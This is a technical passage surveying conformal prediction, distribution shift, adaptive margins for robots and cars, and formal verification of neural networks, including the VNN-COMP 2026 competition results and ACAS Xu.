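Hullman accepts these limitations but disagrees that they make prediction sets unhelpful. She argues that no method captures all uncertainty, so how useful a set is depends on the decision and on what people would use instead. A doctor who sees several possible diagnoses might consider one that a single prediction would leave out. Hullman also says Recht seems to overlook methods that calibrate by label or group. In a comment on her post, the statistician Andrew Gelman distinguishes a series of low-stakes decisions, where people can keep adapting, from one big decision, where uncertainty matters much more.

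A car that replans several times a second can often recover from a wrong prediction about a pedestrian 40 metres away, but not from one made just before impact. Recht's point about later correction is weaker for a ship, which may need minutes to change course. A holdout bound on collisions accounts for recovery because it counts only the errors that the system failed to correct. But it still bounds an average over trials, so his objection to marginal guarantees also applies.

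In *On conformal prediction* (2024), Cherian distinguishes the average over calibration sets from the average over cases and deals mainly with the first. He compares conformal prediction with taking the 90th percentile of the recorded errors. With 100 errors, the percentile method has an average coverage of 89.1%. Conformal prediction uses the next-larger error, which raises the average to 90.1%. But this correction is smaller than the chance variation in coverage between calibration sets, which has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Cherian concludes that the main benefits come from choosing a good score and keeping the calibration data separate from the training data.

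He makes an exception for extreme thresholds computed from small samples, which are common in safety work. With 1,000 trials and a target of 99.9%, the simple method sets the threshold at the second-largest error, and on average 0.2% of new cases exceed it. Conformal prediction's correction raises the threshold to the largest error, which halves that average to 0.1%.

Cherian leaves the average over cases to a later post, but questions whether coverage for each individual case is the right goal. If the input is a complete image and the outcome is the label of the object in it, the image may fully determine the label. The prediction set is then either right or wrong for that image. A pedestrian's next move, however, can remain uncertain no matter how much information the car has.

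### One calibration set, often a small one

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that the usual guarantee is an average over calibration sets. A hospital would see that average only if it kept recalibrating with fresh data, which they consider infeasible. A small calibration set may therefore not be enough, even though the theorem holds for sets of any size.

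They demonstrated this with a network that classifies images of colon tissue, using a coverage target of 90%. With 10 calibration images, average coverage met the target, but 19% of calibration sets gave less than 85% coverage. The Beta law from the first section predicts 0.85^10, or 19.7%. With 200 images, almost no calibration sets fell below 85%.

The same problem arises in driving. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested predicted vehicle paths from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, on 1,000 random splits of the data. Split conformal prediction reached 90% coverage on average, but too few calibration sets gave 90% coverage. Methods designed for calibration-conditional coverage reached 90% with enough of them.

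A robotics team with enough data can therefore answer this criticism by choosing a higher rank, as described earlier. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not generally apply to PAC methods. But dividing the data into groups can bring the problem back. If a team has 200 encounters and 5% of them happened at night, it has only 10 for setting its night threshold. Even if it uses the largest of those 10 errors, there is a 35% chance that coverage at night is below 90%.

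### Whom an average protects

A manufacturer can use the overall miss rate to predict how many misses its fleet will have. In 10,000 encounters like those in the day-and-night example, it should expect about 1,000 misses, 300 of them at night. But the number of collisions also depends on how often a miss leads to one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 daytime misses ends in a collision, compared with 1 in 50 at night. The fleet would then average 0.7 collisions by day and 6 at night per 10,000 encounters, so about 90% of collisions would occur in the 5% of encounters that happen at night.

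If someone walks home along an unlit road every night, the disc covers them only 40% of the time, however high the average coverage is. Overall coverage would also fall, to 77%, if the company extended its night service until 30% of encounters were at night. Separate thresholds for day and night would keep coverage at 90% in both groups, whatever the share of night encounters.

If every car in a fleet uses the same threshold, a bad calibration set affects them all, and its effect does not average out over thousands of encounters. The average over calibration sets would be more relevant to a regulator that approves many models, each calibrated on its own data.

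However, fleets can collect new calibration data much more easily than hospitals can. A car that predicts a pedestrian's position two seconds ahead can usually observe the true position two seconds later, so a fleet can collect thousands of new prediction errors from as many encounters. Kladny and colleagues' criticism is therefore less serious for position predictions than for collision monitors, which need examples of unsafe cases. These are rare on the road and take longer to collect as the car becomes safer.

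## When the conditions of use differ from the conditions sampled

If the company in the previous example extends its night service until 30% of encounters happen in the dark, the coverage of its pedestrian discs falls from 90% to 77%. The car is the same, and pedestrians behave as they did before by day and by night, but the changed mix of encounters breaks the sampling assumption behind every guarantee described so far.

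### Where shifts come from and what reveals them

Distribution shift has four main causes, which show up differently in operation. Unlabelled data here means recordings from the car that don't include the outcome, such as camera images without the true positions.

| Cause | How it shows in operation | Can unlabelled data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes | Errors rise with a season, a district or a new kind of vehicle | Yes if scenes look different, no if people act differently in similar scenes |
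| Simulation differs from reality | Errors exceed the simulated ones from the first day on the road | Yes for differences in images, no for differences in how people or tyres respond |
| The team updates the software | Errors change on the day of the release | The team knows the date, but has to run the new version to learn the effect |
| The robot changes what others do | Errors change after a new margin or driving style, perhaps over weeks | Rarely, because people look the same until they react |

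To check whether the inputs have changed, a team can train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than guessing on images it was not trained on, the inputs have changed. The change may be harmless, for example if the only difference is new advertising along the road. A change that does not show in the images is more dangerous. For example, a city might give pedestrians priority at every crossing, so that more people step out although the streets look the same. No test on images alone can detect this.

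Detecting such a change requires comparing predictions with outcomes, which for position predictions arrive within seconds. If coverage is still 90%, there is a 4.3% chance that the true position will fall outside the predicted region in five or more of 20 independent encounters, so a count that high would justify investigating. A team that runs this check every week would average about two false alarms a year. Undetected objects are harder to monitor, because a car that never detected a pedestrian has no record of the error.

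After updating only the detector, the team can run the new version on recorded images and recalibrate without driving. Recordings are less useful after a planner update, because the new planner takes the car to places it never went under the old one, and other road users may respond differently.

### Reweighting the old data

In the night-service example, the conditions occur in new proportions, but the outcomes in each condition have the same distribution as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Tibshirani and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Their method gives each calibration encounter a weight,

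w(x) = (how often conditions x occur now) / (how often they occurred in the calibration data).

The team divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, including that of the new encounter. The team does not yet know the new encounter's error, so it treats that error as infinite. The threshold is the smallest error at which the normalized weights of all errors up to that size add up to at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

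Suppose the team has 1,000 calibration encounters, 50 of them at night. Each night encounter gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each daytime encounter gets 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74. The 50 night encounters then carry 30% of the weight, and average coverage returns to 90%. The result is less precise, however, because it depends heavily on those 50 encounters. The 1,000 weighted encounters give about as much precision as 432 unweighted ones, by the standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares.

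The old data must also include every condition that occurs in use. *JAWS* (2022) states this requirement formally. If the team never drove at night, the weight for night driving would be infinite, and reweighting could not correct for the missing data.

The ratio is easy to calculate here because only the share of night encounters has changed. For camera images, the team would need the ratio for every possible image. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that correct coverage requires knowing this high-dimensional ratio exactly or approximating it well. A classifier that separates old images from new ones can estimate the ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues obtained correct coverage with estimated ratios, but in a low-dimensional example. If the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, it gives every old image a weight near zero, which leaves almost no data for calibration.

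Angelopoulos and colleagues also point to a version for label shift, where the proportions of the outcomes change but each outcome looks the same as before, as when cyclists become a larger share of road users. For shifts of unknown form, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* proposes weights that the team fixes in advance, such as higher weights for recent encounters. Coverage can then fall below the target by an amount that depends on how much the heavily weighted data differ from the new conditions.

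### Allowing for a shift of limited size

Robust conformal prediction doesn't require the team to know how conditions have changed, only a limit r on how far. The team adds an allowance to the ordinary threshold C:

C_robust = C + Δ(r).

The allowance depends on how the team measures the difference. If the shift can make each error at most r metres larger, the allowance is r metres. If the shift can alter at most a share r of encounters, the miss rate can rise by at most r, so the team calibrates at α − r instead of α. With α = 10% and r = 4%, it would calibrate at 6%.

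Once r reaches α, no finite margin is enough. Extending the night service changes 25% of encounters, so robust calibration with α = 10% would give an infinite radius. Weighting gives a finite radius for the same shift because it uses the fact that the extra encounters are ordinary night encounters, whereas the robust method has to allow for any kind of encounter in their place.

#### Generating data for the new conditions

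The allowance can be smaller if the calibration data are already close to the new conditions. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to generate such data with a diffusion model, a neural network that produces new samples resembling its training data. The car measures something it can observe, such as traffic density, and the model generates prediction errors for that value. The car then calibrates on these errors and adds a robust allowance for the difference between generated and real errors.

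The simulated test had a car and two other vehicles in a two-lane corridor. The researchers created ten environments in which the other vehicles drifted sideways by different amounts, identified each environment by those vehicles' average sideways speed, and trained the model on five of them. When the car planned its path only once, the original calibration data led to frequent safety violations, and generated data without an allowance led to some. With the allowance, coverage met the 90% target in all ten environments, and there were almost no safety violations.

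The guarantee requires r to be a true upper bound on the difference between generated and real errors. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that r is unknown without prior knowledge, and they estimate it using a small amount of data from the new environment. If they have no such data, they use data from the most similar environments, which could underestimate r in conditions unlike any seen before. Generating more samples does not reduce r. With 500 to 1,000 generated samples, each planning step took up to half a second, while the simulation's time step was an eighth of a second.

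#### From simulation to the road

A team can use the same reasoning to correct a margin calibrated in simulation. It recreates real encounters in the simulator and computes the gap for each one, meaning the real prediction error minus the simulated error. Suppose the simulated error is at most C in 99% of encounters and the gap is at most D in 95%. By the union bound, the real error is then at most C + D in at least 94% of encounters, provided the simulated encounters used to calibrate C have the same mix as the recreated ones.

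This correction still requires a lot of road data because the miss rate for the gap counts toward the total. A total miss rate of 1 in 1,000 requires more than 999 pairs of real and simulated encounters, and with that many real encounters the team could calibrate directly on the real errors. The correction is more useful when the team can limit the gap in another way, such as by measuring a distance sensor's maximum error, but no such limit is available for how a pedestrian will react.

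### Adjusting the margin as errors come in

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs neither a ratio nor a limit on the shift. The car widens its margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. One version of the rule is

new margin = old margin + η × (m − α),

where m is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. With α = 10% and η = 10 centimetres, a miss widens the margin by 9 centimetres and a success narrows it by 1 centimetre. If the margin stays within fixed limits, widening and narrowing must balance in the long run, so about one prediction in ten misses. This holds for any sequence of errors, even if an adversary chooses them, as long as the upper limit on the margin never prevents it from widening.

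The guarantee limits the long-run miss rate but not when the misses happen. Suppose a car makes ten predictions a second and starts with a margin of 1.4 metres. A pedestrian walks almost exactly as predicted for nine seconds, then suddenly runs into the road.

| Predictions | Error of each | Margin at start and end | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 90 | 0.3 m | 1.4 m → 0.5 m | 0 |
| 91 to 100 | 1.5 m | 0.5 m → 1.4 m | 10 |

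The miss rate is exactly 10%, as guaranteed, but all the misses fall in the one second when the car needed its margin. The calm period made this worse by shrinking the margin to about a third of its original size. The car could hit the pedestrian during that second, and the sequence would still satisfy the guarantee. A small η slows the shrinking but also slows the response to a real change in conditions.

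#### A drone among moving obstacles

*Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (Hu, 2026) applies this rule to a simulated drone flying among moving obstacles. The drone accepts a plan only if it ends in a safe place and avoids every position the obstacles could reach before then. Those positions depend on how hard the obstacles can accelerate. The software uses separate acceleration limits for slow and fast obstacles and adjusts each between 0 and 1 m/s².

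Hu proves that the average miss rate over T updates is at most

α + (1 − q₁)/(ηT) + U/T,

where q₁ is the initial limit and U is the number of updates in which the ceiling of 1 m/s² stopped the limit from rising further. The second term shrinks over time, but the third need not.

In the hardest tests, the traffic never gave way, and the drone had to reach a refuge outside the traffic lanes. The tracker recorded a miss rate of 10%, against a target of 1%, because obstacles often reversed abruptly enough to exceed the ceiling. In 17% of accepted plans, at least one obstacle went beyond its predicted positions. The drone still had no collisions. It replanned at more than 95% of its control steps, so it usually discarded a plan long before the prediction failed. Obstacles were outside their predicted positions in only 0.093% of the steps the drone flew.

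The drone completed 76% of these flights. It completed 0.7% with the acceleration limit fixed at its ceiling, and 13% with limits calibrated once in advance. A simpler safety system that reacts only to nearby obstacles completed 97% but had 10 collisions. Online calibration therefore made the drone far less cautious, while rapid replanning protected it from most of the resulting errors. The long-run guarantee alone would have allowed many more failures. Hu describes the absence of collisions as a statistical outcome, not an unconditional guarantee, and has not yet tested the system on a physical drone.

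Separate limits for slow and fast obstacles also mattered. In a test where traffic gave way to a stationary drone, a single shared limit missed 59% of the slow obstacles. Fast obstacles mostly held their speed, which lowered the shared limit and made it too low for the slow ones when they abruptly started moving.

### When a software update changes the data

Adding a safety margin is also a software update, so it can change the errors it was meant to cover. A team may measure a model's errors under one controller and add a margin for them, only to create a new controller that produces larger errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this turns a system that is always safe into one that is always unsafe.

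A vehicle starts at a distance x of between 0 and 1 from a wall. The controller's model predicts that a positive command u increases this distance, but in reality it decreases it:

- model: x changes at the rate u
- reality: x changes at the rate −(1 + x)u

The team collects data with a constant command of −0.3. The model predicts that the vehicle will approach the wall, but the vehicle moves away, so every run is safe. For two-second runs, the 90% threshold for the model's error is 1.34. The team adds this threshold as a safety margin in a new controller, which is meant to keep the vehicle clear of the wall even if the model is wrong by 1.34. The controller applies a command of 1.34 − 0.5x, which is always positive here. In every run, this command drives the vehicle into the wall and the model's error exceeds 1.34.

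Few teams would use a model with the direction reversed, but milder versions of the problem can arise whenever the size of the error depends on the controller's actions. *Perceive With Confidence* avoided a similar problem by calibrating on the worst error from any viewpoint.

An update does have one advantage over other shifts, which is that the team knows exactly what it changed. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to avoid estimating the ratio between old and new data. They start with an old policy that is known to be safe and a new one that performs better but is untested. For each action a in situation x, the ratio is

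(probability that the new policy chooses a) / (probability that the old policy chooses a).

The team can calculate both probabilities from its own software. If the environment still responds to each action as before, reweighting the old policy's recorded losses by this ratio estimates the new policy's risk. The method caps the ratio, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. It uses the old data to choose how high the cap can be while keeping the average loss within the user's limit.

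Prinster and colleagues tested this on tasks including medical question answering and molecule design, but not on robots. Applying it to a car would raise two difficulties. Many planners always choose the same action in the same situation, so the old policy gives most of the new policy's actions a probability of zero, and the ratio of new to old probability is infinite. The ratios for successive decisions also multiply. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to make each of 100 decisions, the ratio for the whole sequence is almost 14,000, and a few recorded trips would dominate the estimate.

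### When the car changes how pedestrians behave

Other people may also respond to the update. Suppose a team calibrates a margin from recordings of pedestrians in front of a car that passes close to them. With the margin, the car slows earlier and leaves more space. Some pedestrians who used to wait now step out, so the prediction errors change and the margin is no longer valid. A new margin would change the car's behaviour again.

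Ordinary weighting cannot correct for this circular dependence. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that the standard method assumes the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data. Here it does, because the calibration data determine the margin, which determines how the car drives and therefore how pedestrians behave.

#### Limiting the effect of each update

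Two papers from November 2025 address this problem. In the first, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues limit how much each change in the car's driving can change the pedestrians' movements, and widen the margin by that amount.

1. Start with a margin so wide that the car is safe however pedestrians respond.
2. Drive with this margin, record new encounters, and compute the conformal threshold q of the prediction errors.
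3. Choose the next margin r so that r ≥ q + β × (largest change in any of the car's commands).
4. Plan with the new margin and repeat from step 2.

The Lipschitz constant β limits how far a pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the car's commands. Step 3 is circular, because the new commands depend on the new margin. The team can search for the smallest margin that satisfies the condition, or use a second constant that limits how much the commands change per metre of margin. Multiplying the two constants gives κ, the most that a one-metre change in the margin can change the prediction errors. If κ is below 1 and q is no larger than the current margin, the next margin is

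r_new = (q + κ × r_old) / (1 + κ).

If β and κ are true limits and the planner always finds a path, each update has a PAC guarantee. The target in the experiments was 90% safety with 95% confidence. The confidence applies to each update separately, so after 20 updates the chance that every margin was valid could be as low as 36% (0.95^20).

In the first experiment, a simulated pedestrian walked at a constant speed but was pushed away when the car came near. The predictor ignored this push. The car recorded 1,000 runs per update and had to keep a distance of 0.8 from the pedestrian. Its margin shrank and settled at about 0.78, and the predicted region contained the pedestrian in at least 90% of runs. With a margin of about 0.54, calibrated once and never updated, coverage fell almost to zero. Recalibrating after each update without the β term also brought coverage close to zero at first, but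 it recovered as the margin stabilised.

A pedestrian outside the region is not necessarily in danger, and this simulated pedestrian always moved away from the car. Real pedestrians may step towards a car because it has slowed down, which the experiment did not test.

In the second experiment, a drone flew among five others in a simulator, with 200 runs per update. The initial margin was 8 metres, the first threshold was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five updates the margin was about 1 metre, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. No collisions occurred with any of the four methods tested, including the two that never updated their margin. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour, so the experiment shows that the method can reduce an excessive margin, but it does not show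 that the method's correction prevents accidents.

The margin for the five drones was the largest of five thresholds, one per drone. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues state that this makes the guarantee hold for all five at once, but each threshold allows a 10% miss rate for its drone. The union bound therefore guarantees only 50% coverage for all five together, although the observed coverage stayed above 90%.

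#### Where the Lipschitz constants come from

The guarantee depends on β, and the paper offers two ways to obtain it. The first is a formula that combines limits on how strongly the car responds to its commands and how strongly the pedestrian responds to the car. Effects compound at each time step, so β grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For the simulated pedestrian, if the car never comes closer than 0.8, the formula gives a β of about 190 over 50 steps. Changing the car's speed by 0.01 would then widen the margin by 1.9, more than twice the final margin of 0.78, although it would move the car by at most 0.05. At shorter distances, the simulated push can reverse direction abruptly as the car passes, so the formula gives no finite β.

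Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far too cautious even for plans of moderate length. As an alternative, they run the system with a range of margins and use the steepest change between any two as an estimate. Under certain assumptions about the data, this estimate is an upper limit that holds with a stated confidence. The chance that it is wrong lowers the confidence of the whole guarantee.

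This is feasible in a simulator, which can replay the same pedestrian with the same intentions in front of two different cars. On a real street, each encounter happens once, so nobody can observe how that pedestrian would have reacted to a slightly faster car. The team would also need to test driving styles there before it had established that they were safe.

Human decisions raise a more basic problem because they can change abruptly with a car's speed. A pedestrian may cross in front of a car travelling at 29 km/h but wait for one at 30 km/h. That can shift the pedestrian's position by several metres, so any valid constant would be enormous. For the drones, the researchers set κ to 0.6 without showing how they obtained it. This value exceeds the limit of 1/3 in their convergence theorem, although the margin did settle in the experiment. Safety needs only a true κ below 1, but the experiment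 does not establish that 0.6 was a true limit.

#### Repeating until the margin settles

In the second paper, *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) calibrate a margin, drive the car with it, recalibrate on the new encounters, and repeat until the margin barely changes. They move only part of the way towards each new threshold to avoid sudden jumps, and they do not try to guarantee every update. Once the margin is stable, the car's behaviour and the responses of others no longer change between rounds, so the calibration data match the conditions of use again.

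The test used simulated vehicles that cross a circular area while avoiding one another. Each method had 1,000 calibration runs. The one-time method used them all at once, and the repeated methods divided them into four rounds of 250. A miss means a vehicle left its predicted region. The permitted miss rate was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

| Method | Collisions (two / three vehicles) | Misses (two / three) | Reached goal safely (two / three) |
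|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43% / 35% | – | 57% / 25% |
| Calibrated once | 0% / 2.3% | 0.3% / 40% | 91% / 89% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 0.5% / 1.0% | 12% / 11% | 97% / 88% |
| Calibrated repeatedly, predictor retrained | 1.5% / 0% | 4.1% / 7.1% | 97% / 97% |

A margin calibrated only once was far too wide with two vehicles, and the car sometimes got stuck facing the other vehicle. With three vehicles, all using margins, it was too narrow, and its miss rate was four times the permitted rate. Repeated calibration brought the miss rates close to or below their targets. The one-time margin led to fewer collisions with two vehicles, but the difference was only one to three runs out of 200, which could easily be chance.

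The theory again relies on Lipschitz constants. One limits how much the conformal threshold changes when the data change, and the other limits how much everyone's behaviour changes when the margin changes. If their product is below 1, each round brings the margin closer to a single stable value. Binny and Dixit assume that the product is below 1 and argue that this is plausible if the planner's solution changes smoothly, but they do not measure the constants. With three vehicles and a fixed predictor, the margin appeared to settle after four rounds but later began to oscillate, which suggests that the assumption failed.

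The early rounds are also unsafe. In the three-vehicle test with retraining, vehicles left their predicted regions 71% of the time in the first round that used a margin, then 27%, 12% and 7% in the next three. A team would therefore have to run these rounds in a simulator or on a closed track, where people may not behave as they do on the street. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method can in principle run on the road from the start, but only if the team has a valid β and an initial margin wide enough to be safe and narrow enough to let the car move.

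A team does not need the constants if it freezes the whole system, including its margin, and records new encounters with it. The new data include people's responses to this car, so a holdout bound or a conformal check is valid again until the margin changes. Pedestrian behavior can still shift later, even if the system stays frozen, if people learn over several months that the car always stops for them and begin to step out more often.

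## What a formal proof about a neural network establishes

The guarantees described so far depend on how often each kind of trial occurs, so they can fail when conditions change. A formal proof about a neural network covers every input in a stated region regardless of how often each occurs, including inputs too rare to turn up in any sample. The proof stays valid as long as the network is unchanged and its inputs remain in the region.

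### A region, a property and a proof

To verify a network f, engineers first choose an input region X, usually a box that gives each input a lower and an upper limit. They then choose a property, which is a condition on the network's output. The claim to prove is

for every x in X, f(x) has the property.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove this claim or find a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output breaks the property. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier runs out of time or its calculations are too imprecise, it returns "unknown".

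For image classifiers, the most common property is local robustness, which means that the label stays the same across a region. The region contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel value. If ε is 1/255, each value may change by at most one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

### A bound worked out by hand

Suppose a drone has two height sensors, with readings x₁ and x₂ scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A tiny network measures how much they disagree:

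- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU, the most common building block in these networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.2. This holds because y is the difference between the readings, and that difference is at most 1.

Interval bound propagation pushes the limits of the region through the network one layer at a time.

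1. The smallest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1. The same limits hold for x₂ − x₁.
2. ReLU turns the interval from −1 to 1 into the interval from 0 to 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The upper limit of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property. h₁ equals 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and h₂ equals 1 only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so they cannot both equal 1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. Several methods can account for the dependence.

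| Method | Cases to check | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals over the whole region | 1 | 2 |
| Intervals after splitting x₁ at 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Intervals after splitting both inputs at 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Splitting by which reading is larger | 2 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, no splitting | 1 | 1 |

Which reading is larger determines whether each ReLU is on or off, so there are two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is zero and y is x₁ − x₂, which cannot exceed 1. The other case is the same with the readings swapped.

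Linear bounds instead limit each hidden value by a linear function of the inputs. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding the two cancels the readings and gives y ≤ 1. The bounds are still imprecise for other inputs, such as equal readings, where they allow an output of 1 although the true output is 0. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

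Leading verifiers therefore combine linear bounds with branch and bound. They bound the network's output over the whole region. If the bound is too loose, they split the region, or split a ReLU into its on and off cases, and repeat the process on each part until they have proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. Mixed-integer programming, another exact method, gives each ReLU a variable that is 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on, and a general-purpose solver searches the combinations.

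### Why exact answers can take so long

A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Bounds often show that many ReLUs stay on or off throughout the region, which leaves far fewer to split. But every known exact method still takes exponential time in the worst case, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete.

One test in the annual competition for verifiers shows why finding counterexamples can be slow. Its designer translates logic puzzles into networks whose inputs each stand for a statement that is true (1) or false (0). One output reaches 1 only if the statements satisfy every clause of the puzzle, and a second output rules out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could find counterexamples in polynomial time for every network would also solve all such puzzles in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P equals NP.

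That limit applies to the hardest cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers solved all 100 of these puzzle networks, which had up to 100 inputs. Difficulty also depends on how a network is built. Another test rewrites networks to compute the same function with more ReLUs that can switch on or off within the region, which makes the same property harder to prove.

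### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its neural-network version uses 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five inputs that describe the two aircraft's relative position, directions and speeds. It scores five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

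One property covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, nearly straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft at high speed. In that case, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Engineers can write such a situation directly as a box because the network has only five inputs, all measured quantities.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified these networks in 2017 with a solver called Reluplex. Individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now sets 186 problems from the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026, three verifiers solved all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A counterexample shows only that one advisory breaks the property as written, and the two aircraft could still avoid a collision. A proof about a single advisory does not show that a whole encounter ends safely, because that also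 depends on later advisories and on how both aircraft move.

### What the 2026 competition solved

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later there were 13 verifiers and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

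This percentage depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of them came from one set of very small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, which the winner solved completely. Without that set, the winner's share falls to 91%. The results for image networks vary much more.

| Networks | Parameters | Allowed changes to the input | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for comparison | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 |
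| Indoor object recognition | up to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 99 of 100 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | up to 76,000 | Up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Up to between 1 and 15 in every pixel value | 36 of 45 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, but only 62% for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region and the kinds of operations in the network. Of the 45 traffic-sign problems, 36 were solved, all by finding a counterexample, and no verifier proved any of the properties.

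The designers also select problems to be neither too easy nor too hard, so the solved share doesn't estimate how many properties of a real vehicle engineers could prove. A test of six image classifiers trained to be verifiable gives a better indication. With up to 1,000 seconds per problem, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 problems undecided. The most accurate classifier labelled 85% of test images correctly, but the verifier could prove that the label would stay the same under changes of 2/255 for only 60%.

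Each of those proofs is certain, but the 60% is a statistic from 10,000 test images. Applying it to new photographs requires the same sampling assumption as a holdout bound. A robustness proof covers one photograph and its close neighbours, so it doesn't show whether a proof will exist for the next photograph a car takes.

#### How far to trust a verifier

A proof is only as reliable as the program that finds it. In the main track, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of these errors came from a bug in how an early version of one verifier output its counterexamples, but the winner also had one error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

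Wrong proofs can also go unnoticed. One verifier in the competition reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The problems' designers had already removed the images for which a strong attack could find a counterexample, so the organizers have no easy way to show that any of these proofs is wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

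Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while the computer in a vehicle rounds each result. If a property holds only by a tiny margin, the network could violate it in operation despite a correct proof. The organisers encounter the same problem when they check counterexamples close to the limit, and results can change with the software that runs the network.

Some entrants also use statistical methods. NNV, for example, turns to conformal prediction for networks that are too large for its exact methods.

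### Why "a pedestrian is present" is not a region of pixel values

The most important property of a car's camera network is that it reports a pedestrian whenever one is present. To prove this, engineers would need an input region that contains every image with a pedestrian and no image without one, and a box cannot be such a region.

Suppose two photographs show a person standing in the same position in front of a wall. In the first, the person's coat is dark and the wall is light, so the person's pixels have a value of 0.2 and the wall's pixels 0.8. In the second, the values are reversed. The smallest box that contains both photographs allows every pixel to take any value from 0.2 to 0.8, so it also contains a plain grey image with every pixel at 0.5, and pictures of empty roads in shades between those limits. A proof that the network reports a pedestrian for every image in this box would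 also prove that it reports a pedestrian in those pictures of empty roads.

Other convex shapes have the same problem, because any convex region that contains the two photographs also contains their average, which is the plain grey image. Engineers could instead use many small boxes, one around each photograph of a pedestrian, but if the pedestrian moves slightly to the left, hundreds of pixels can change from 0.8 to 0.2, and the new image falls outside the box. Covering all positions, clothes, lighting and backgrounds would take an unmanageable number of boxes. A program that described the whole region correctly would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so engineers could use it in the car instead of the network.

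The competition's image problems use substitutes for this property. For a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, at least one box must still identify the same object after small changes to a particular image. α,β-CROWN solved 66 of these 72 problems. For indoor object recognition, the region covers camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 36 km/h travels in a millionth of a second.

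Engineers can cover larger changes by adding a generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image. In one test, the generator receives a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats both as one network with five inputs, and the winning verifier solved 20 of 21 such problems. These proofs cover every image the generator can draw from the permitted numbers. They apply to a real camera only if the generator can draw what the camera would record, and engineers usually have to check this by sampling.

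### Networks inside a control loop

When a network receives measured distances and speeds instead of images, engineers can specify a meaningful range of inputs and try to prove something about how the vehicle will move. A verifier starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every command the network could give. It then calculates where the vehicle could be at the next control step and repeats from there. The result includes every state that the model can reach, whereas a reachable set estimated from sampled runs may miss some.

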